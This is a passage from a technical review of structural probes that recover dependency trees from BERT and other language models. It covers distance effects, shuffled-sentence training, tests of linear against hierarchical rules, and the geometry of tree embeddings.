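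One tree that fits this description has the links The–keys, keys–to, keys–rattle, cabinet–rattle and the–cabinet. It would score three out of five, or four out of five against the Stanford tree for the same sentence, in which keys–to is correct. A serious mistake about the verb can therefore lower UUAS by very little, and the size of the drop depends on the annotation scheme.

The mistake was more common when the attractor next to the verb had the same grammatical number as the subject, and when the verb had the wrong form. Word order can't explain either effect, because changing "cabinet" to "cabinets" leaves every distance the same. The probe must be responding to whether the noun and the verb could belong together.

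These findings don't all carry over to BERT. The main results appear to be for Mistral-7B, and Diego-Simón and colleagues say that the problem with prepositional phrases was somewhat milder in BERT-large, which has bidirectional attention. This makes sense because a left-to-right model computes the vector for "keys" before it reaches "rattle", so that vector can't contain information about the verb, whereas BERT's can. Later work on BERT-base confirms the fall in accuracy with distance. The results on depth, predictability and grammatical number are best treated as applying to the larger models until someone examines BERT as closely.

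The trained probes were far more accurate than a baseline built from linear distance, and generally more accurate than the raw vectors. That baseline links only neighbouring words, so it can't recover any link between words further apart. Even a probe whose accuracy drops sharply with distance therefore finds links that the baseline can't.

### Differences between grammatical relations

Vigneaux and colleagues broke down BERT-base's score by type of link. Their treebank has 42 grammatical relations, such as subject, object and article. The structural probe isn't trained on the names of these relations, so the differences in accuracy show how easily it can recover each kind of link from the vectors.

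The relations the probe recovered best were mostly set patterns, such as the words of a fixed phrase ("as well as") or a passive verb and its auxiliary. The worst included links between clauses, such as the one between "burned" and "forgot" in "the cookies burned because I forgot them in the oven". Frequency doesn't explain the gap, since the training sections contain 6,210 links to adverbial clauses like this one and 7,448 to passive auxiliaries. The probe also recovered objects somewhat better than subjects, which tend to be further from their verbs.

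Averaged over relations, accuracy fell steeply over the first few words of distance and then almost levelled off. For many relations, accuracy falls roughly in a straight line against the logarithm of distance, so it drops about as much between one word and two as between four and eight. Accuracy for links to "not", to auxiliaries and to forms of "be" fits this pattern almost perfectly.

Clausal complements are an exception, because the probe's accuracy on them hardly falls as the distance between the linked words grows. In "I think he needs cookies", this relation links "think" to "needs". Clausal complements cover the widest range of distances of any relation, and a tenth of them span 17 words or more. Adverbial clauses also link two verbs and span equally long distances, but they are among the relations the probe recovers worst. If the probe used only linear distance, it should treat the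 two relations alike at any given distance.

To find out what does predict a relation's accuracy, Vigneaux and colleagues fitted a regression to all 42, giving more weight to common relations:

accuracy ≈ 1.045 − 0.252 m + 0.163 s − 0.082 H

Here m and s are the mean and standard deviation of the natural logarithm of the distance between the linked words, and H measures how varied the heads are. Together they account for 73.6% of the variation between relations (R² = 0.736).

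Doubling all the distances in a relation would add ln 2, or about 0.69, to m and leave s unchanged, so the predicted accuracy would fall by about 17 percentage points. The coefficient for s is positive because a relation with widely spread distances usually has many short links and a few very long ones, and the short ones are easier to recover.

H is an entropy that treats similar words as partly the same:

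H = −Σ_x p(x) log₂ Σ_y Z_xy p(y)

Here p(x) is the share of the relation's links whose head is the word x, and Z_xy is the similarity of x and y, from 0 to 1. H would be 0 if every head were the same word or a perfect substitute for it. If the heads are equally common and completely dissimilar, doubling their number adds 1 to H and lowers the predicted accuracy by about 8 points. The variety of the dependent words had no comparable effect.

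Vigneaux and colleagues interpret the effect of H as a limit on abstraction. A fully abstract representation of "object of a verb" should work equally well for every verb, but the probe does better when a relation's heads resemble one another. This may partly explain the flat curve for clausal complements, since a small family of verbs such as "say" and "think" introduces them in newspaper text. Neither word order alone nor a perfectly general grammar would produce the effect of H.

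The same three effects appeared with the same signs in four other models, although the effect of spread was not statistically significant in one. BERT-base had the highest UUAS of the five, at 0.815, compared with 0.783 for GPT-J, which has 6 billion parameters. In BERT-base, deeper layers were also better at recovering long links. However, the regression describes averages for 42 relations in one English corpus, with one trained probe for each set of vectors, and it can't show that distance causes the errors.

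### Models trained on shuffled sentences

A more drastic way to study word order is to remove it from a model's training data. Sinha, Jia and colleagues (2021) did this in *Masked Language Modeling and the Distributional Hypothesis* with RoBERTa, which has BERT's architecture but a revised training procedure. They shuffled every sentence in 16 gigabytes of books and Wikipedia so that no word stayed in its place. Words from the same sentence stayed together, so the model could still learn that "keys" often occurs with "cabinet", but it was never trained on normal English. For other versions, they kept chunks of two, three or four words intact.

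After fine-tuning on ordinary text, the fully shuffled model trailed the normal one by a surprisingly small 3.3 points on average on a standard set of language-understanding tasks. It also did well on some trained syntactic probes, where shuffled models sometimes almost matched the normal one. Shuffling did hurt performance when Sinha and colleagues tested syntax through the model's own predictions, without training a probe. They concluded that trained probes may be a poor test of syntactic knowledge.

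If the structural probe had this weakness, a high score would mean little. Vigneaux and colleagues therefore ran it on the fully shuffled model and repeated their regression:

| | BERT-base | Shuffled RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|
| Best UUAS | 0.815 | 0.093 |
| Coefficient of mean log distance | −0.252 | −0.002 |
| Coefficient of spread | +0.163 | −0.060 |
| Coefficient of head variety | −0.082 | +0.014 |
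| R² of the regression | 0.736 | 0.195 |

A UUAS of 0.093 is less than a fifth of the word chain's score and about what random guessing would give. A tree over n words has n − 1 links, out of n(n − 1)/2 possible pairs, so a random tree contains any particular gold link with probability 2/n, which is 10% for a 20-word sentence. The probe recovered neither the grammatical tree nor the order of the words from the shuffled model's vectors.

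This is strange, because the shuffled model's vectors do contain information about word order. In *Word Order Does Matter (And Shuffled Language Models Know It)*, Ravishankar, Abdou and colleagues (2022) trained linear classifiers on vectors from the final layer to decide which of two words comes first in a normal sentence. The classifiers were right 80% to 82% of the time for the normal model, 65% to 72% for the fully shuffled one, and about half the time for a model without position vectors. A linear regression that predicted each word's position had an R² of 0.68 for the normal model, 0.60 for the shuffled one, and 0.03 for the one without position vectors.

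Ravishankar and colleagues traced this to word-order information that survived the shuffling. Sinha and colleagues had shuffled whole words before the tokenizer split the rarer ones into pieces, so the pieces of a word stayed together in the right order. The model could learn from these pieces what it means for two tokens to be adjacent. Short sentences also kept some of their original word pairs by chance. Even when the shuffling was done after the splitting, a faint signal remained, because some words are more common in short sentences than in long ones.

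The puzzle is partly resolved if the shuffled model encodes each word's position only roughly. With an R² of 0.60, the typical error in a 20-word sentence would be between three and four words. That is accurate enough to guess which of two words comes first much of the time, but not to identify a word's immediate neighbour, which the word chain requires.

But this can't be the full explanation. Vigneaux and colleagues also probed the shuffled model's input vectors, which contain each word's identity and position vector, and every layer scored between 0.084 and 0.093. Hewitt and Manning got a UUAS of 26.8 from ELMo's context-free vectors, which contain no positions. It isn't obvious why shuffled training would prevent a linear map from getting anything from a word's identity or position. A technical fault, such as a mismatch between words and vectors, would also produce chance-level scores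 in every layer. Until someone repeats the experiment, the 0.093 score is weak evidence about what shuffled training does.

Sinha and colleagues also tried to recover dependency trees from their models, using a different kind of probe. According to Ravishankar and colleagues, the models that kept chunks of two to four words did only marginally worse than the normal one, and the fully shuffled model did worst. That probe included extra networks taken from a parser, so it could do some of the parsing itself, using the order information that had leaked through. Ravishankar and colleagues suspected that the shuffled models came close to the normal one mainly on links between neighbouring words. If the score of 0.093 holds up, the contrast with the structural probe would fit Hewitt and Manning's claim that their method is much stricter.

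Even a flawless version of this experiment couldn't decide between trees and word order, because random shuffling destroys both the linear patterns and the grammar that a model might learn. Vigneaux and colleagues point out that they used all permutations, including those that no rearrangement of the same tree could produce. A more informative experiment would train a model on sentences whose branches have been swapped while each phrase stays together, which would vary the word order without changing the tree.

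### Why does distance matter?

The fall in accuracy with distance is well established, in BERT and in other models. Linear distance is probably one of several things the probe uses, with more influence when other clues are weak. The vectors may encode linear distance, which the probe could use as a substitute for tree distance because half of the gold links join neighbours. This would explain the fall in accuracy, and it fits the confusion over "cabinet" and "rattle" well, but it doesn't fit the flat curve for clausal complements or the effect of grammatical number.

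Diego-Simón and colleagues suspect that the problem lies in the probe's training data, where links between neighbouring words are by far the most common kind. A matrix that fits these links well and the rest poorly would still score respectably. This skew affects training less directly than it might seem, though, because the structural probe trains on the distances between all pairs of words, not just the linked ones. A 20-word sentence has 190 pairs, and only 19 of them are links.

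There is better evidence that the probe causes some of the problem. On the same artificial sentences and vectors, the Polar Probe's accuracy fell more slowly with distance than the structural probe's. The two probes differ only in their training objectives, so the vectors, at least in the model tested, must contain some information about longer links that the structural probe doesn't extract.

Vigneaux and colleagues argue that the treebank does not cause the fall in accuracy with distance, because the shuffled model showed no such fall when tested with the same corpus and probe. This comparison is not very convincing, because the shuffled model's accuracy was already at chance for short links and had no room to decline. A model that was accurate on short links and showed no decline on longer ones would have been a counterexample.

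People also find long links harder, and Vigneaux and colleagues cite several studies of this. Like the probes, people are prone to mistakes when a second noun intervenes or the verb has the wrong form. Diego-Simón and colleagues consider this resemblance superficial, because a single prepositional phrase is enough to make a probe produce a wrong tree, while people have little trouble with such sentences.

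The comparison also mixes two tasks. An attractor can lead a person or a model to choose the wrong verb form when it differs in number from the subject, as in the errors that Linzen and colleagues measured. The Polar Probe is more likely to be misled when the attractor has the same number as the subject, because it then looks like a possible subject for the verb. An attractor could therefore mislead a probe in a sentence where the model would easily choose the right verb form.

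There may be a more indirect connection with people, through the text they write. Writers tend to keep linked words close together, so any system that learns from their text could reasonably favor short links, and BERT may do so. The probe also learned from human text, the treebank, and could have picked up the same preference separately. Diego-Simón and colleagues add that BERT may store long links in a form that no linear map can read, or may get some of them wrong.

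They recommend training probes on artificial sentences with many long and deeply nested links. If such a probe then recovered more long links in ordinary text, the vectors must already have contained the information. If it didn't, the more likely explanation would be that BERT's vectors lack the information or that a linear map can't extract it, and distinguishing between the two would require a nonlinear probe.

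## What happens when a linear rule and a hierarchical rule give different answers?

When a probe correctly links two neighbouring words, either grammar or word order could be responsible. A more direct test uses sentences where the two give different answers. Lin and colleagues ran such a test on BERT, with a design adapted from Chomsky's argument about children. The training sentences fit both a linear and a hierarchical rule, but the test sentences fit only the hierarchical one.

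### Training on sentences that fit both rules

In the main task, a classifier had to pick out the auxiliary verb of the main clause. In a training sentence such as "the cat will eat the fish that can swim", that verb is "will", which is also the first auxiliary. A classifier that always picked the first auxiliary would make no mistakes on the 40,000 training sentences.

In the 10,000 test sentences, such as "the cat that can meow will sleep", a relative clause puts another auxiliary before the main clause's auxiliary. In this example, the linear rule picks "can" and the hierarchical rule picks "will".

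The classifier scores each word separately, using a weighted sum of the numbers in that word's BERT vector. Lin and colleagues scored all seven words and took the word with the highest score as the answer. The classifier never compares "can" with "will", so if "will" gets the higher score, BERT's vectors for the two words must already differ in a way that reflects their roles.

On the test sentences, the classifiers for both BERT-base and BERT-large were right more than 85% of the time past layer 5, and those for BERT-base were nearly perfect from layer 4 to layer 11. When a classifier was wrong, it had almost always picked the first auxiliary. Accuracy rose steeply over the first four layers, levelled off and then slowly declined, much as it does for the structural probe.

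Recovering trees can't provide this kind of evidence. Hewitt and Manning fitted their matrix to gold trees for all sorts of sentences, so it could learn any cue that helps with the difficult ones. Lin and colleagues trained their classifier only on examples where the linear rule works, so the labels gave it no reason to prefer the hierarchical rule. Their test score also covers only cases where the two rules disagree, whereas nearly half of the links that count towards UUAS join neighbouring words.

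However, a classifier could pass without any notion of a main clause, by ignoring the first auxiliary after each "who" or "that" and picking the one that remains. This rule is always right because, in the artificial grammar that generated the sentences, every relative clause begins with "who" or "that", has exactly one auxiliary and never contains another relative clause. The training sentences even provide evidence for the rule, since "can" in "the fish that can swim" counts as a wrong answer. To support it, BERT's vectors must distinguish auxiliaries inside relative clauses from the rest, which requires more information than a word's position in the sentence but much less than a tree.

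### Compound nouns and possessives

A second task, finding the subject noun, gave much less consistent results. The subject was always the first noun in training, and Lin and colleagues used two kinds of test sentence in which it wasn't:

| | Example | First noun | Subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | the bee can sting the boy | bee | bee |
| Compound noun | the queen bee can sting | queen | bee |
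| Possessive | the queen's bee can sting | queen | bee |

BERT-base was nearly perfect on compound nouns in its later layers, but BERT-large scored below 50%, which Lin and colleagues give as chance. When BERT-large was wrong, it consistently picked the object of the sentence, which neither rule would pick. The researchers could not explain this. BERT-large has the higher UUAS on the structural probe, so a good probe score doesn't guarantee that a simple classifier can find the subject of a short artificial sentence.

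Both models did poorly on possessives, improving only gradually towards the later layers. Lin and colleagues suspect that the cause is the "'s", which BERT treats as a separate token. In "She's sleeping", the same token is an auxiliary, and the word before it is the subject. If BERT treats the "'s" in "the queen's bee" as an auxiliary, "queen" will look like a subject. They suggest that BERT may be using local cues like this one, without a unified representation of the whole sentence's structure.

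This is a conjecture, and another explanation doesn't require BERT to misparse anything. In "the queen bee", the word "queen" only modifies "bee". In "the queen's bee", "the queen" is a complete noun phrase with its own article. A classifier that learned to pick the main noun of the first complete noun phrase would choose "bee" in the first case and "queen" in the second. This roughly matches BERT-base's pattern, and the rule is consistent with the training sentences. The failure on possessives may therefore come from the rule the classifier happened to learn, even if BERT's vectors contain the right structure.

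### How position information fades

It would be easier to believe that BERT uses the hierarchical rule if its vectors no longer contained the information that the linear rule needs. Lin and colleagues found some evidence that this information fades. Their classifiers could identify a word's position almost perfectly in layers 1 to 3, but much less well from layer 4 onward. They tested only BERT-base, on *Wall Street Journal* sentences of 10 to 30 tokens.

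In the later layers, the classifiers found the second token more easily than the ninth. Lin and colleagues attribute this to parts of speech. Only a few kinds of word commonly begin an English sentence, so a vector that identifies a word as an article also suggests an early position. Accuracy for early positions therefore probably overstates how much position information is left.

The loss of position information also varies between tokens. According to *Exploring the Role of BERT Token Representations to Explain Sentence Probing Results* (2021), full stops and the marker that ends a passage keep some of it in the upper layers, unlike other frequent tokens. *On Identifiability in Transformers* (2019) reports that most vectors can still be matched to their input tokens throughout BERT, so position can't be all that keeps tokens distinct.

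In *Give it Space! Explicit Disentangling of Positional and Semantic Representations in Encoders*, Lequeu, Barboule and Piwowarski (2026) studied a newer six-layer model that, like BERT, adds a learned position vector to each token at the input. They used linear regression to predict a token's position in a 512-token document, with an R² of 0.99 in the first layer, 0.82 in the fifth and 0.24 in the last.

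Information about position seems to last much longer here than in Lin and colleagues' test, but a regression can score well with only rough estimates of position. Over 512 positions, an R² of 0.82 corresponds to a typical error of about 63 tokens, and an R² of 0.99 to about 15. A vector could therefore show roughly where a word is in a document without showing whether it was fifth or sixth in its sentence.

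Lequeu and colleagues also predicted how far through its own sentence or line each token was. The R² rose from 0.20 in the first layer to 0.80 in the third, then fell to 0.46 in the last. The input does not encode this position directly, so the model must compute it. The middle layers of such a model can therefore contain considerable information about word order within a sentence.

Position information may also fade for reasons unrelated to hierarchy. In another version of their model, Lequeu and colleagues reserved a separate part of each vector for position. When the model used the whole vector to predict missing words, position became much harder to read from the last layer. This did not happen when the model used only the rest of the vector. Predicting words apparently causes the final layer to lose position information. It is less clear whether this explains the drop that Lin and colleagues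 saw in layer 4 of 12, because that layer is far from the output.

### Attention to the subject

Lin and colleagues also examined BERT-base's attention weights. For a verb, they averaged its weights on the subject and on a distracting noun phrase over a layer's 12 attention heads, which compute separate sets of weights. They then calculated a confusion score:

confusion = −log₂ [ a_subject / (a_subject + a_distractor) ]

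Here, a is the verb's average attention weight on each noun phrase. The score is 0 if the subject gets all of this attention and 1 if the two noun phrases share it equally. The last column below converts the mean scores back into shares of attention. These shares are approximate because the mean scores are averages of logarithms.

| Sentence | Mean confusion | Subject's share |
|---|---|---|
| the cat near the dog does sleep | 0.97 | 51% |
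| the cat near the dogs does sleep | 0.93 | 52% |
| the cat that can comfort the dog does sleep | 0.85 | 55% |
| the cat that can comfort the dogs does sleep | 0.81 | 57% |

Each of these sentences has only one grammatical subject, so attention that followed grammar perfectly would score 0. The actual scores are much closer to an even split, but they differ in ways that make linguistic sense. A distractor causes more confusion when it has the same number as the subject. It also causes more in a prepositional phrase than in a relative clause, as it does for people. Distance from the verb can't explain this second difference, because the relative clause moves the subject further from the verb and leaves the distractor next to it, which should increase confusion.

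The scores also improve with depth. Lin and colleagues' fitted line puts the subject's share in "the cat near the dogs does sleep" at about 41% in layer 1 and about 66% in layer 12. But the subject is the first noun phrase in all four sentences, so a general preference for first nouns could explain much of this. Averaging over heads could also hide a single head that finds subjects reliably.

The results for reflexive pronouns are weaker. In "the lord that can hurt the prince could comfort the witch by himself", "himself" can only refer to "the lord". The score was 1.49, close to the 1.58 for an even split between three nouns. In a regression over all the reflexive sentences, adding a distractor of the right gender raised the score by 0.60 if grammar allowed the pronoun to refer to it and by 0.57 if it didn't. Lin and colleagues contrast this with reading experiments, in which people had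 little trouble with such distractors when interpreting reflexives.

### Comparing vectors without a classifier

In *Picking BERT's Brain*, Lepori and McCoy (2020) used representational similarity analysis, a method from neuroscience, to test which noun a verb's vector reflects more. They did not train a classifier, so they avoided the question of what a classifier learns.

They took the last-layer BERT-base vectors for "is" and "are" in about 1,900 sentences such as "The doctors by the cars are ugly". Both nouns in each sentence had the same number, so the verb's form did not indicate which one was the subject. They measured how dissimilar the verb vectors were for every pair of sentences in a sample of 200. Then they built a second set of vectors by joining a context-free vector for the verb to one for the subject ("doctors"), and a third set using the other noun ("cars") instead. If BERT's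 verb vectors reflect the subject more than the other noun, their dissimilarities should correlate better with those of the second set than with those of the third.

Lepori and McCoy did the same for pronouns, in sentences such as "The person believes that the politician loves himself". These are the average correlations over 100 samples, with a noun from outside the sentence as a baseline:

| Vector | Grammatically linked noun | Other noun | Absent noun |
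|---|---|---|---|
| Verb, after a prepositional phrase | .524 | .478 | .440 |
| Verb, after a relative clause | .667 | .651 | .600 |
| Reflexive ("himself") | .717 | .696 | .663 |
| Ordinary pronoun ("him") | .726 | .715 | .691 |

The linked noun has the highest correlation in every row. Measured from the baseline, the other noun's effect is about 45% to 76% as large, although differences between correlations are only a rough guide. A verb's vector therefore reflects both nouns, which may be one reason probes sometimes link a verb to an attractor.

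The noun linked to the verb is again the first noun in the sentence. The pronouns are a better test because "himself" must refer to the politician, the nearer noun, while "him" can refer to the person but not the politician. Neither "first noun" nor "nearest noun" picks out the right noun for both pronouns, though a separate linear rule for each pronoun would.

In a third test, Lepori and McCoy analysed the vector of the marker that BERT places before a sentence. Researchers often use this vector to represent the whole sentence. For sentences like "The person moves a lamp", the vector matched the verb best (.301), then the object (.185) and the subject (.113). This fits a hierarchical account, because the verb is the root of the dependency tree.

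Lepori and McCoy also trained classifiers to decide whether two words were linked, given the BERT vector for a verb or pronoun and a context-free vector for the other word. The classifiers did no better than always giving the most common answer. We can infer little about BERT from this, because the classifiers could only add up separate contributions from the two vectors. Most nouns could appear in either position, so the answer depended on how well the two vectors matched, which a sum can't express.

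### When an onion chops a chef

The meanings of words often reveal their grammatical roles. Given "chef", "chopped" and "onion", most people can guess that "chef" is the subject without knowing the word order. Papadimitriou, Futrell and Mahowald (2022), in *When classifying grammatical role, BERT doesn't care about word order*, therefore tested BERT on sentences such as "The onion chopped the chef".

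One experiment trained a small network to distinguish subjects from objects by their BERT-base vectors, using 864 of each from ordinary text. For nouns in their usual role, the network did well from the input vectors onwards. For nouns in an unusual role, it did poorly in the early layers and improved gradually over the first half of BERT's layers. An average over all nouns would hide this difference, because most nouns in ordinary text have their usual role.

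They then swapped the subject and object in real sentences, so both versions contained the same words. In the higher layers, the network classified the nouns accurately in both versions. BERT must therefore be using word order here, since nothing else distinguishes the two sentences.

To check whether the network treated early nouns as subjects, Papadimitriou and colleagues trained and tested it on sentences in which no word had moved more than two places. It scored close to chance on nouns in unusual roles, even though nouns near the start of a sentence mostly stayed there. But moving a noun two places in a short sentence can put it on the other side of the verb. The linear rule "a noun just before the verb is its subject" could therefore explain both results. The experiment shows that BERT's vectors reflect word order when meaning is misleading, but not whether BERT uses a tree to work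 out grammatical role from that order.

### Which rule does a learner prefer?

When training data fits several rules, the rule a model learns depends on its biases as well as on the information available to it. *Can neural networks acquire a structural bias from raw linguistic data?* tested BERT-large's own biases by fine-tuning the whole model on sentences that fit more than one rule. Each of the four tasks had 20 training runs. The score is the share of test pairs in which the model classified both sentences correctly, and guessing would give 25%.

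| Task | Pairs correct |
|---|---|
| Recognising well-formed questions | over 99% in every run |
| Deciding whether an embedded verb is in the past tense | median over 99% |
| Matching a reflexive to its antecedent | median over 92% |
| Deciding whether a negation permits a word like "any" | median about 0% |

The tense task is the most informative because the researchers invented an arbitrary rule for it, whereas BERT may already have learned the English rule for questions from ordinary text. BERT-large still generalised the tense rule based on clause structure rather than word position.

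The failure with "any" is hard to interpret. Six of the 20 runs consistently grouped together the sentences with a word like "any" near the end, but in those sentences the word was also in the main clause, so the grouping could reflect either word order or syntactic structure. People also tend to accept some of the ungrammatical examples, such as "Kids who won't see the cats get any dogs".

*Can neural networks acquire a structural bias from raw linguistic data?* acknowledges that no test of this kind can eliminate every surface rule. It estimates that a surface rule with a one-in-four chance of matching the hierarchical answers in each task would match them in at least three of the four tasks only about 5% of the time. This estimate treats the tasks as independent, so it is probably too low, because all four use similar relative clauses.

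In *Learning Which Features Matter*, Warstadt, Zhang and colleagues (2020) distinguished the features a model represents from those it tends to use. They trained RoBERTa models on 1 million to 1 billion words and also tested the standard version, which was trained on about 30 billion. In one task, every positive training example had a main verb ending in "-ing" and contained the word "the". The test sentences showed which of these features the model had used.

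When only the grammatical feature fit the labels, most of the models could learn it, even those with little pretraining. When both features fit, they usually used the surface one. Only the standard version tended to use the grammatical feature, and it still often used the surface one. In another task, it needed just 10 unambiguous examples in 10,000 to adopt the grammatical rule. A model that adopts the linear rule may therefore still have the hierarchical information, so BERT's failures in Lin and colleagues' tests are weaker evidence than its successes.

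The random seed can also determine which rule a model learns. Qin, Saphra and Alvarez-Melis (2024), in *Sometimes I am a Tree*, trained small Transformers from scratch to form questions, using 50 random seeds for each set of training data. The data also included statements that the model only had to copy. All 50 models failed to learn the hierarchical rule when none of these statements had a relative clause between subject and verb, and most learned it when all of them did. With some mixtures of the two kinds of statement, the runs that stabilized scored either 0% or 100% on sentences where the two rules give different answers, depending on the seed.

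Lin and colleagues' classifier is much simpler, so its initial weights probably matter less. But they tested BERT-large from only one training run, and its strange results on compound nouns might not appear in another run.

*Disjoint Processing Mechanisms of Hierarchical and Linear Grammars in Large Language Models* (Sankaranarayanan, Hadfield-Menell and Mueller, 2025) tests whether linear and hierarchical rules depend on different parts of a network in newer models. It compares normal grammars with artificial ones based on position, such as one that always makes "doesn't" the fifth word ("a woman reads a doesn't chapter"), and identifies the neurons that matter most for judging each grammar. The normal grammars shared far more of these neurons with one another than with the positional grammars, and disabling the neurons for normal grammars did more damage to judgments about normal sentences.

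However, they made the ungrammatical examples for all the normal grammars by swapping the last two words, which in English produced endings such as "chapter a". Neurons that respond to an article after its noun would help with every one of these grammars, and detecting that error requires only word order.

Most of these experiments use artificial sentences, which can give different results from natural ones. In *Once a Tree, Always a Tree?*, Yamaguchi, Taniguchi and colleagues (2026) trained small left-to-right models on Wikipedia text containing no sentences where the agreement rules "match the subject" and "match the nearest noun" give different answers. The models got 51% to 56% right on artificial agreement tests, where guessing gives 50%.

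Yamaguchi and colleagues then included informative sentences in an earlier stage of training, before the ambiguous English text. English sentences raised accuracy by 5.5 points on the artificial tests and 8.5 on natural sentences. German sentences raised it by 1.7 points on the artificial tests but lowered it by 2.5 on natural sentences. The natural test set was much smaller, so the German decline may be noise. The small gain on the artificial tests could also have come from regularities in how the researchers constructed the test sentences.

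## Could any high-dimensional space yield trees?

For any one sentence and any tree, some matrix can almost always arrange the sentence's vectors into that tree, so the structural probe has to use the same matrix for every sentence. But 768 dimensions might be enough for a single matrix to fit many unrelated trees, and the probe's success would then tell us little about BERT. The way a tree fits into a space helps show how far this objection extends, and it also explains why the probe uses squared distance.

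### A separate direction for each link

Hewitt and Manning could not explain why squared distance worked better than plain distance. Coenen, Reif and colleagues (2019), in *Visualizing and Measuring the Geometry of BERT*, gave a mathematical reason. Put the root of the tree at the origin. To place any other word, start from the word it depends on and take a step of length 1, at right angles to every other step in the tree. For "The keys to the cabinet rattle", this gives:

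| Word | New link | Position |
|---|---|---|
| rattle | none (root) | (0, 0, 0, 0, 0) |
| keys | to "rattle" | (1, 0, 0, 0, 0) |
| The | to "keys" | (1, 1, 0, 0, 0) |
| to | to "keys" | (1, 0, 1, 0, 0) |
| cabinet | to "to" | (1, 0, 1, 1, 0) |
| the | to "cabinet" | (1, 0, 1, 1, 1) |

The path from "The" to "cabinet" has three links. Subtracting one position from the other gives (0, −1, 1, 1, 0), whose squared length is 1 + 1 + 1 = 3. In general, a path of m links consists of m perpendicular steps of length 1, so by Pythagoras's theorem its two ends are at squared distance m. Each word's squared distance from the origin also equals its depth in the tree.

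A tree over n words can be copied exactly in n − 1 dimensions, one for each link. No exact copy can use fewer, because all exact copies of a tree have the same shape.

Plain distance can match a tree's distances exactly only if the tree is a chain with no branches. In the example, "keys" has links to "The", "to" and "rattle", so each of these three words should be at distance 1 from "keys" and 2 from the other two. If "The" and "to" are 2 apart and "keys" is 1 from both, then "keys" must be exactly halfway between them on a straight line. By the same reasoning, "keys" is halfway between "The" and "rattle". But then "to" and "rattle" are both at the point directly opposite "The", so the distance between them is 0 instead of 2.

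Coenen and colleagues also prove that no power of distance below 2 works for every tree. Suppose a centre has k leaves, all at distance 1 from it. However we arrange the leaves, at least one pair is no further apart than √(2 + 2/(k − 1)), which approaches √2 as k grows. For the p-th power of that distance to equal 2, the pair's distance in the tree, the two leaves must be 2^(1/p) apart. This is more than √2 whenever p is below 2, so with enough leaves some pair is too close. Powers above 2 allow exact copies of trees, but nobody has found a simple description of those copies.

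Wattenberg and Viégas (2024), in *Relational Composition in Neural Networks*, therefore call the squared distance natural for trees. But the proofs are about trees in general and would hold even if BERT contained no syntax.

### Do BERT's vectors look like this?

BERT probably doesn't keep track of which directions are still free, but it may not need to, because random directions in a high-dimensional space are nearly perpendicular. Coenen and colleagues define a "random branch embedding", in which each word's vector is its parent's vector plus a random one of length about 1. In d dimensions, the squared distance between two words m links apart then averages m, with a standard deviation of m√(2/d). (Their printed formula for the standard deviation is different, but this one follows from their definition.) In 1,024 dimensions the typical error is about 4%, so the squared distance between words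 four links apart would usually be between 3.8 and 4.2.

To compare BERT with these ideals, they took the vectors for "The field has reserves of 21 million barrels" from layer 16 of BERT-large, applied the structural probe's matrix B and projected the result onto two dimensions. The picture looks like both the perpendicular construction and the random-branch version, and unlike a completely random arrangement. This is weak evidence, because the comparison was made by eye and training B had already pushed the vectors towards such a shape.

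Coenen and colleagues also measured the squared lengths of the links, which are all 1 in the perpendicular construction. In BERT-large, the average for each relation ranges from about 1.2 for adverbial clauses to about 2.5 for passive auxiliaries and fixed phrases. They suggest that BERT's version of syntax has a quantitative side that dependency grammar lacks. The probe can still recover long links, because a link gets into the spanning tree by being shorter than the alternatives. Vigneaux and colleagues found that fixed phrases and passive auxiliaries were among the easiest relations to recover from BERT-base, and adverbial clauses among the hardest.

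The direction of the link between a word and its head also tends to reflect their grammatical relation, which high dimensionality alone doesn't predict. Chi, Hewitt and Manning (2020), in *Finding Universal Grammatical Relations in Multilingual BERT*, studied a version of BERT-base trained on 104 languages. They applied the probe's matrix and subtracted each dependent's vector from its head's. The differences formed clusters that largely matched the standard grammatical relations, such as subject or adjective, though the probe was never given those labels.

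Such clusters can't be perfectly tight if the distances are to be right. If every link between an article and its noun had exactly the same direction, "The" would be offset from "keys" exactly as "the" is from "cabinet", so the two articles would be as far apart as their nouns. Their squared distance would be 2, although their tree distance is 4. The spanning tree would still be correct, because all five links would remain the shortest distances. BERT could therefore score perfectly on UUAS while using the same direction for all links of one kind, but its DSpr would be lower.

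### How many trees can one matrix fit?

The dimensionality objection starts with BERT's vectors and maps them onto the perpendicular construction. The example sentence has five pairs of linked words, and subtracting one BERT vector from the other in each pair gives five differences. Unless the vectors are specially arranged, none of these differences is a linear combination of the others, so we can freely choose where a linear map B sends each one. If B sends them to five mutually perpendicular unit vectors, the mapped word vectors reproduce the gold tree exactly.

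The same recipe works for the word chain, or for a tree drawn at random, and for any sentence with up to 769 words.

It also works for several sentences at once. A 23-word sentence has 22 links, so 34 such sentences have 748 links, which is still below 768. One matrix can almost always fit an arbitrary tree to each of the 34 sentences.

There is also an upper limit of about 1,167 sentences, at 23 words each, beyond which the probe generally cannot fit arbitrary trees exactly. The predicted distances depend on B only through the symmetric matrix BᵀB, which has 768 × 769 / 2 = 295,296 free entries. Each pair of words gives one linear equation in those entries, and a 23-word sentence has 253 pairs, so more than 1,167 such sentences give more equations than unknowns.

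The probe's usual training set contains about 800,000 links, equivalent to some 36,000 sentences of 23 words, which is far above both numbers. B can't store that many unrelated trees exactly, and even if it could, storing them would not help with the test sentences.

These counts leave open how well B could fit unrelated trees approximately. Limisiewicz and Mareček (2020), in *Introducing Orthogonal Constraint in Structural Probes*, tested this with a control task in which they trained the structural probe on BERT-large's vectors for web sentences but replaced the gold trees with random ones. Even on the probe's training sentences, the rank correlation between predicted and target distances reached only 0.242 at the best layer. With the gold trees, it was 0.843 on new sentences. They suspect that even the 0.242 comes largely from general properties of trees. For example, two words that are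 each one link from a third must be two links from each other.

The most direct answer to the objection is that the probe failed when the trees had nothing to do with the sentences, even though the vectors, number of dimensions and kind of target were the same in both cases.

### How many dimensions do the trees need?

Hewitt and Manning varied the number of dimensions after the transformation by giving B fewer rows. Accuracy stopped improving at about the same point, 64 or 128 dimensions, for ELMo and both sizes of BERT. Chi and colleagues found the same for multilingual BERT.

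A smaller matrix has less freedom, but this is only a limited second answer to the objection. Fitting arbitrary trees to 34 sentences takes only 22 dimensions after the transformation, since every sentence can reuse the same 22 perpendicular directions. Using 64 dimensions does lower the upper limit, from about 1,167 sentences to about 186.

The rank of 64 may also reflect the size of the trees more than any property of BERT. Representing a 50-word tree exactly takes 49 dimensions, and longer sentences are rare in the test data. Hewitt and Manning wondered why three different models all needed about the same rank. This may be because all three had to represent trees of the same size.

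Approximate copies can make do with less. Limisiewicz and Mareček measured this by rewriting the probe. Any matrix B is equivalent to a rotation, followed by a stretch along each axis, followed by a second rotation:

B = U D Vᵀ

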